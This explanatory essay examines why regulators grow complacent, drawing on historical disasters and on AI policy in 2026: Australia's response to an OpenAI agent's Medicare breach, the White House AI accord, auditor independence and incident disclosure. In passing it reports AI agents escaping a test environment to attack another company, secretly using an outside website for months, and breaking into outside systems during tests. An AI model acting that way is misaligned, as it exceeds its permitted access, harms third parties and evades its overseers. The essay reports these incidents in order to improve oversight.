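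The breach can't have caused these earlier steps, because nobody in the government knew about it until September. Public opinion may have contributed to them. In June a poll by the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, found that 64 per cent of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. The breach probably sped up the new policy and made it stricter. Ministers announced the regulator and the review of criminal law only afterwards.

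Australia's record with technology may even have made it more ready to act. It appointed an online safety regulator in 2015, and since December 2025 it has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on popular social media platforms. Johanna Weaver, a former Australian cyber negotiator at the United Nations, thought this history positioned the country to lead others on AI. The record shows that Australia was willing to regulate, but not that the regulation worked.

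### "Among the best in the world"

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The planned regulator would be able to penalise AI companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly. At the same press conference, Marles said the review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections". *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that he also called the agencies in charge "among the best in the world at what they do" and said Australians should feel enormous confidence.

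The government published the recommendations that day but held back the review itself, so nobody outside the government could check what Marles had said about it. Albanese suggested the review was held back for national security reasons. The public evidence was mixed. In 2024 the ANAO, Australia's national audit office, had found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents were only partly effective. But Services Australia runs Medicare and does not oversee the country's cyber security, so the audit did not directly contradict Marles.

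PM&C has since published the review, and it supports Marles only in part. Officials praised the procedures for malicious attacks and called Australia's approach to cyber security "world-leading". But PM&C had worked with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's main cyber security agency, and with Services Australia and others whose work was under examination. Their assessment of themselves is weak evidence of how they rank in the world. Even if Marles was right, these agencies' skill is in defending against deliberate attacks. He drew reassurance from that skill on the day his government accepted that its arrangements had not suited a different task.

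### Did trial and error work?

Someone who believes in trial and error could point to Australia as a success. An agent did something it should not have, but the damage was small, and within two months of OpenAI's email the government had agreed to a regulator and a review of the criminal law. The American response to car crashes, by comparison, took decades. Detailed rules passed in 2024 would probably have dealt with automated decisions and missed the problem that arose. The companies seem to have learned from it too, since OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

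Australia learned of the breach from an OpenAI email, which weakens this account. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise. Services Australia would then have had a clean record, which officials could have cited as evidence that existing arrangements were working. Trial and error depends on people noticing errors, and here only the company that made the error noticed it. OpenAI noticed because it went looking. By October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour, which a smaller developer could not afford.

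The quick repair has also mostly not been made yet. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027, and it announced the penalties without having set their size. The review asked ministers only to "consider" mandatory reporting, but they have since said the new standards will require it.

If a company risks prosecution for every incident it finds, it has a reason not to look hard for them. Australia could follow aviation's example and be more lenient with companies that report promptly.

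The government also wants to work more closely with AI developers. The review recommended exchanging staff with them and encouraging them to do more of their research in Australia. Officials need the developers' knowledge because nobody else knows as much about how the models behave, but the confidence trap also begins with close cooperation.

Independent experts would reduce that dependence. The government has assigned the assessment of models to its AI Safety Institute, which it set up under the plan with about A$30 million. After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked how the government would find enough qualified people and make sure of their skills.

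## Which warning signs can be seen before a failure?

Nobody outside OpenAI could have foreseen the Medicare breach, though anyone could have looked up whether companies had to report such incidents. Outsiders do better with questions they can check like this than by asking whether officials are complacent, because complacency is a state of mind that investigators easily find once something has gone wrong. The historical cases suggest seven signs that left some trace in rules, budgets, speeches or records before the failure.

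### Seven signs

| Sign | Past case | What to look for in AI policy | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rests on a lack of disasters, not on tests | Greenspan's 2005 speech cited how well banks had coped in 2001–02 | Officials who cite earlier technologies, or a lack of known harm, as evidence of safety | Partly present: a British minister compared AI to the internet, but also cited tests of models before release |
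| The rules assume away the worst case | Japan's 1990 guide covered only a short power cut | A danger missing from official plans, with no estimate of its likelihood | Hard to check: in September, campaigners were still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models |
| Regulated firms supply the safety evidence | Boeing's engineers did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX's software | Who chooses, pays and briefs the testers | Present: six companies have agreed to hire their own auditors by 31 December |
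| Standards stay still while the technology changes | In 2000 Congress left most private derivatives largely unregulated, and credit derivatives then grew sixfold from 2001 to 2004 | The date of the last revision, and what models have learned to do since | Partly present: the companies' minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, but a British AI law has no timetable |
| Officials hear of near misses late, or count them as successes | NASA accepted O-ring damage on flights that landed safely (visible only inside NASA) | The time between an incident and its public report | Present: companies have published many incidents, but some of them late |
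| Safety staff go because they seem unnecessary | The Coast Guard cut its radar staff at Valdez from 60 to 36 | The staff, budget and powers of the bodies that test models | Not visible in Britain or Australia, which have both founded AI institutes since 2023, though Britain's can't require companies to show it their models |
| Dissenters must prove the danger | TEPCO's managers put off acting on a 15.7-metre tsunami estimate (visible only inside TEPCO) | What happens to a release date when staff object | Present at least once: OpenAI executives told staff who raised concerns that testing had to keep to the schedule |

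Outsiders could read Greenspan's speech and Japan's guide, but not NASA's waivers or TEPCO's estimate. Near misses and dissent are therefore the warning signs most likely to stay hidden. An institution that reports neither may have none, or it may lack a way to uncover them.

Staff numbers are of little use as a warning sign unless they are compared with the workload. NASA cut its safety workforce while launching more often. If an AI institute doubles its staff while the number of models it should test grows fourfold, each model gets half as much staff time as before.

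### Signs that good institutions share

The list of warning signs comes mostly from institutions that failed, so we also need to check it against ones that did well. Aviation, which has done well, shows several of the signs. Manufacturers' engineers produce most of the evidence that an airliner is safe, and safety rules don't require an airliner to survive losing a wing.

Aviation regulators have also relaxed rules because of a good record. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to let some fly up to 120 minutes away, and in 1988 up to 180, because jet engines had become much more reliable. Twin-engined jets now cross the oceans safely every day.

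The FAA could monitor the risk of letting twin-engined aircraft fly up to 180 minutes from a suitable airport because the record contained small failures. It wanted engines to shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 engine-hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would have about 16 shutdowns a year. If the rate doubled, the FAA would see about 32 and could withdraw its permission, probably long before two engines failed on the same flight. A record showing only that no meltdown or rogue AI has occurred gives no similar warning that the risk is rising.

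Medicine regulators also depend on industry evidence, since companies run and pay for most trials of their own drugs. But the US Food and Drug Administration receives data on individual patients, can redo the companies' analyses, and inspects trial sites. Relying on company evidence is therefore a much weaker warning sign when the regulator can check it.

Unchanged standards do little harm if the technology hasn't changed either. Most organisations make dissenters prove their case, and most would stop working if any objection could halt them. The Onagawa nuclear plant survived the 2011 tsunami under the same regulators and blackout rule as Fukushima Daiichi, so warning signs in a regulator's rules can't show which of its plants is in danger.

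Suppose that five of 100 regulated dangers will lead to a disaster in the next ten years, and that one of the signs is present in four of those five and in 30 of the other 95. A danger with the sign then has a 12 per cent chance of leading to disaster, compared with 1.5 per cent for a danger without it. That is a good reason to inspect the 34 dangers with the sign first, but predicting disaster for all 34 would be wrong in 30 cases. Counting how many signs a danger has doesn't solve this, because one weak regulator tends to produce several of them at once.

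### Who checks the companies?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, addresses the companies' control over safety evidence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should control the risks of their models during training and use, including the risk that a model gets into other people's systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone.

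The accord had no dates until December. Each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will only "aim" to hold the first board review by 31 January (White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

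All of this is voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The auditors' independence matters more than the dates. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on auditor independence in 2013. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors kept reporting figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For about half of several hundred factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less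 likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. It would be easy to pay auditors from a central fund and assign them at random. Repeating their measurements would be harder, because two people can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare results, but there is no agreed measure of how well a company controls its models.

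British safety regulators had to charge sites for the cost of inspecting them. Black reports that the inquiry into the Buncefield explosion found that this could strain regulators' relations with site operators.

Sparrow argued that company evidence deserves distrust even when nobody is dishonest, because most experts on a new technology work for the firms that sell it and naturally stress its benefits. He therefore thought it "exceedingly dangerous" for regulators to rely on industry's assurances about a complex risk that the public isn't watching. He saw imagining the worst as the regulators' job because industry has little incentive to do it.

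Investigations after an incident raise the same difficulty. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another AI company. OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations it had invited in, published a 91-page one (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Few industries have opened themselves to outsiders so quickly, but OpenAI set the terms. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), three outside researchers got a few days in its offices and could examine only about a week of events, which excluded a related break-in to OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups need to stay on good terms with the company to keep their access.

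The US National Transportation Safety Board needs manufacturers' help to investigate air accidents, and it lets Boeing's engineers take part in investigations of Boeing's aircraft. But the board decides what to examine and for how long, and it has a legal right to the evidence, so a company can't narrow the inquiry or end it early.

### Reports that arrive late

AI companies have published more about their near misses than Japan's power companies did. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems during tests, and Meta disclosed one. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test it had run itself. These reports are evidence against the idea that the industry treats near misses as successes.

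The timing of disclosure is less consistent. OpenAI disclosed the July attack the day after it began working with the victim, according to the statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It said nothing specific about an earlier incident, in which its agents had used somebody else's website for months, until Reuters reported it, although some of its staff had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to others it had already described, and conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

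That explanation resembles NASA's treatment of the O-rings, where each new piece of damage seemed to be a type that managers already understood. OpenAI may well have been right that the harm was small, but a company with an interest in keeping an incident quiet should not be the only one to decide whether it is new.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies with the most capable general models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code of practice OpenAI signed covers security breaches and serious harm, and that the website incident did not fit cleanly into either category. Australia's procedures for malicious attacks had the same weakness. A rule that applies only to familiar kinds of harm will miss a novel risk. A better rule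 would require a report whenever a system acts outside the limits its operators set, whether or not it hurts anyone.

A regulator would also have to read the reports carefully, because the number of incidents depends on how honestly companies report them as well as on how dangerous their systems are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Someone who ranked companies by these counts would conclude that the company that publishes most is the most dangerous, and companies would soon publish less. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, avoids that problem by collecting incidents from the press, but journalists never hear about most near misses. Its entries, such as *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*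 (2026), also rely on an AI system to decide what counts as an incident.

In 2001 Denmark made reporting mandatory for pilots and air traffic controllers. To reduce their fear of punishment, it promised them confidentiality and freedom from penalties for most mistakes in return. Controllers had reported about 15 cases of aircraft getting too close in the previous year. In the first year of the new system they reported 40 to 50, according to a 2004 paper by the Global Aviation Information Network, an aviation safety group. Most of the earlier cases must have gone unreported, because flying had not become three times as dangerous in a year.

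The Danish figures show that such a system produces reports, but they don't show whether it prevents crashes. Preventing crashes requires someone to be able to work out what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep logs of what an agent did, documents describing the system, and information about the tools it could use, and give them to investigators on request. Without the logs, a report written three months later depends on what people remember and choose to tell.

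### Warnings from inside

Months before the July 2026 attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time (The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026)). As with the warnings at Valdez, hindsight affects this story, because nobody has published the warnings at OpenAI that were not followed by a failure. But the executives' reply addressed the schedule rather than whether the employees were right.

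Past success probably didn't start OpenAI's security lapses. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The company had no great commercial success to be complacent about then. The race to release models is a simpler explanation, though several years without a serious incident probably made the warnings less persuasive.

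OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers worries about AI safety, treats retaliation as misconduct, and asks staff who are unsure to "tell us anyway". Policies like this make it safer to speak, but they don't oblige anyone to act. A firm could go further by requiring a written answer to each concern from somebody whose bonus and reputation don't depend on the release date. Dissenters would then get an answer without having to prove the danger, and the firm wouldn't have to stop for every objection.

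Staff need a way to report problems outside the firm when the firm won't listen. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 41 per cent of the cases to light in health care, where those who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap suggests that people who know about wrongdoing often keep quiet because they have too much to lose by speaking.

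Fraud is easier to report than a novel risk because a false invoice breaks a known law, while someone who thinks a model needs closer monitoring may have no broken rule to point to. California passed a law in 2025 that protects certain AI company staff who report a danger of catastrophe, even if no rule has been broken. Timing also matters, since in Bhardwaj and Akkermans's simulation, whistleblowers prevented the disaster only when they spoke up much earlier.

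### Stress tests and rehearsals

A *stress test* checks whether an institution would survive a disaster that has not happened. It is the most direct remedy for confidence based on a record without disasters, and most of the evidence on how well it works comes from banks.

In 2009 American regulators estimated how the 19 largest banks would cope with a worse recession. They found that ten of the banks needed a combined $75 billion more capital, published the figures, and made the banks raise the money. Economists at the New York Fed later found that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. However, the regulators' scenario was not very severe. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9 per cent in 2009, below the actual figure of 9.3 per cent.

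Europe's bank stress tests went worse. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably, and by October governments were rescuing it. Dexia had lent heavily to weak governments and relied on short-term loans, but regulators had left the worst case, a default by a euro-area government, out of the test.

The big American banks survived the Covid-19 recession of 2020, when unemployment reached 14.7 per cent, well above the 10 per cent in the Fed's harshest stress-test scenario that year. Years of stress tests had left them with more capital, which probably helped, as did trillions of dollars of government support. Nobody can separate the two effects. In 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after interest rates rose sharply. The Fed had not yet begun to stress-test it, and the harshest scenario for other banks assumed that rates would fall.

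Stress tests can also create false confidence. From 2002 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies, ran a stress test that both firms kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in 2008. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists in the Federal Reserve system, found that the test was misleading mainly because the regulator never updated the model's statistics and tested for too mild a fall in house prices.

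British regulators tried to fix this in 2009 by adding *reverse stress tests*, in which a bank supposes that it has failed and works backwards to what could have caused the failure. This keeps the bank from leaving out a disaster merely because it seems unlikely. An AI company could, for example, suppose that an agent had been inside another organisation's network unnoticed for eight weeks, then ask which of its monitors would have had to miss it.

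Rehearsals test people in the same way. Their value also depends on the scenario, as Britain's influenza exercises showed, and on whether officials follow up. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent five days rehearsing for a hurricane that would flood New Orleans. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later, they had not finished the plans that the rehearsal called for.

Practice can carry over to an unexpected danger when the skill is general. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, Rick Rescorla, head of security at the bank Morgan Stanley, made its staff practise evacuating. On 11 September 2001, nearly all of its roughly 2,700 employees in the South Tower got out. They had some warning because the other tower was hit first, but the drills worked for an attack by aeroplane that nobody had rehearsed. Shutting down an AI system quickly and telling everyone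 it affects are also general skills.

Sparrow suggested a safeguard that needs even less foresight. Shipbuilders divide hulls into compartments so that a hole in one doesn't sink the ship, and he thought the financial system had lost its equivalent compartments over the previous fifteen years. Limits on what a single AI agent can reach would contain failures in the same way.

### Exemptions that expire

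Rules often go out of date through exceptions. Each of NASA's waivers for the O-rings was a small decision, and nobody had to justify them all together.

An airliner may fly with certain equipment broken, but each item on the approved list has a repair deadline, typically three, ten or 120 days depending on how much it matters. After that, the aircraft stays on the ground unless the airline gets an extension. If the airline does nothing, the rule applies again, whereas at NASA doing nothing let the exception continue. No study seems to have isolated how much these deadlines contribute to aviation's safety, so the case for them rests mostly on logic.

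Expiry dates on whole laws have a mixed record, and when everything expires, busy people renew it without reviewing it. From 1976, more than thirty American states passed sunset laws, which would close many agencies unless legislators renewed them. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies.

In AI, automatic expiry suits narrow permissions best. If a regulator or a company's safety team lets a model run with weaker monitoring, the permission could lapse after 90 days or when a more capable model replaces the current one. Similarly, posts removed in staff cuts could be restored unless a test shows that the smaller team catches as many planted faults as the larger one did.

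People outside the institution also need to be able to see the rule and its exceptions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House in September to publish its framework for reviewing the most advanced models, so that Congress could use it while writing its own rules. Security may justify keeping some details secret, but it is a poor reason to withhold the list of dangers reviewers look for.

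### When the danger never comes

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine influenza virus that experts thought might resemble the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. About 45 million people had been vaccinated when the government halted the programme in December, and no pandemic came. About one extra person per 100,000 vaccinated, or roughly 450 in total, developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

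Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the decision for the government in 1978. One of their criticisms was that officials had treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, though they didn't blame officials for taking the virus seriously. If officials had made the vaccine and then waited for signs that the virus was spreading, a false alarm would have wasted money without paralysing anyone.

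Overreaction can also follow a danger that was real. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people used less heating as a result, and that this caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident itself caused.

Most of the measures against the seven signs, such as logs, incident reports, auditors and rehearsals, are like making the vaccine, because they cost money but can be dropped later. Halting a model's release is more like injecting it, because if the model would have found flaws in hospital software, those flaws stay unfixed while regulators wait. Even the cheaper measures are a heavier burden for small firms.

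A precaution that goes unused isn't necessarily an overreaction. Suppose a spill team costs $5 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of damage if a tanker hit a reef, and the chance of that is 1 in 100 each year. The team saves $10 million a year on average, twice what it costs. But there is an 82 per cent chance that no tanker will hit the reef in twenty years. An auditor who judged the team only by the spills it had handled would then very probably recommend closing it.

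The public tends to judge in the same way, according to Sparrow. People blame a disaster on "regulatory failure", and when there hasn't been one for a while they complain that "regulation is suffocating the nation". He thought regulators and safety specialists should use quiet times to remind people of what had gone wrong before and what still could. The officials of 1976 show the risk of such warnings. Each vivid warning about something that doesn't happen makes the next one harder to believe. Regulators are more likely to keep people's trust if they give the odds along with the warning and say in advance what evidence would make them stand down.
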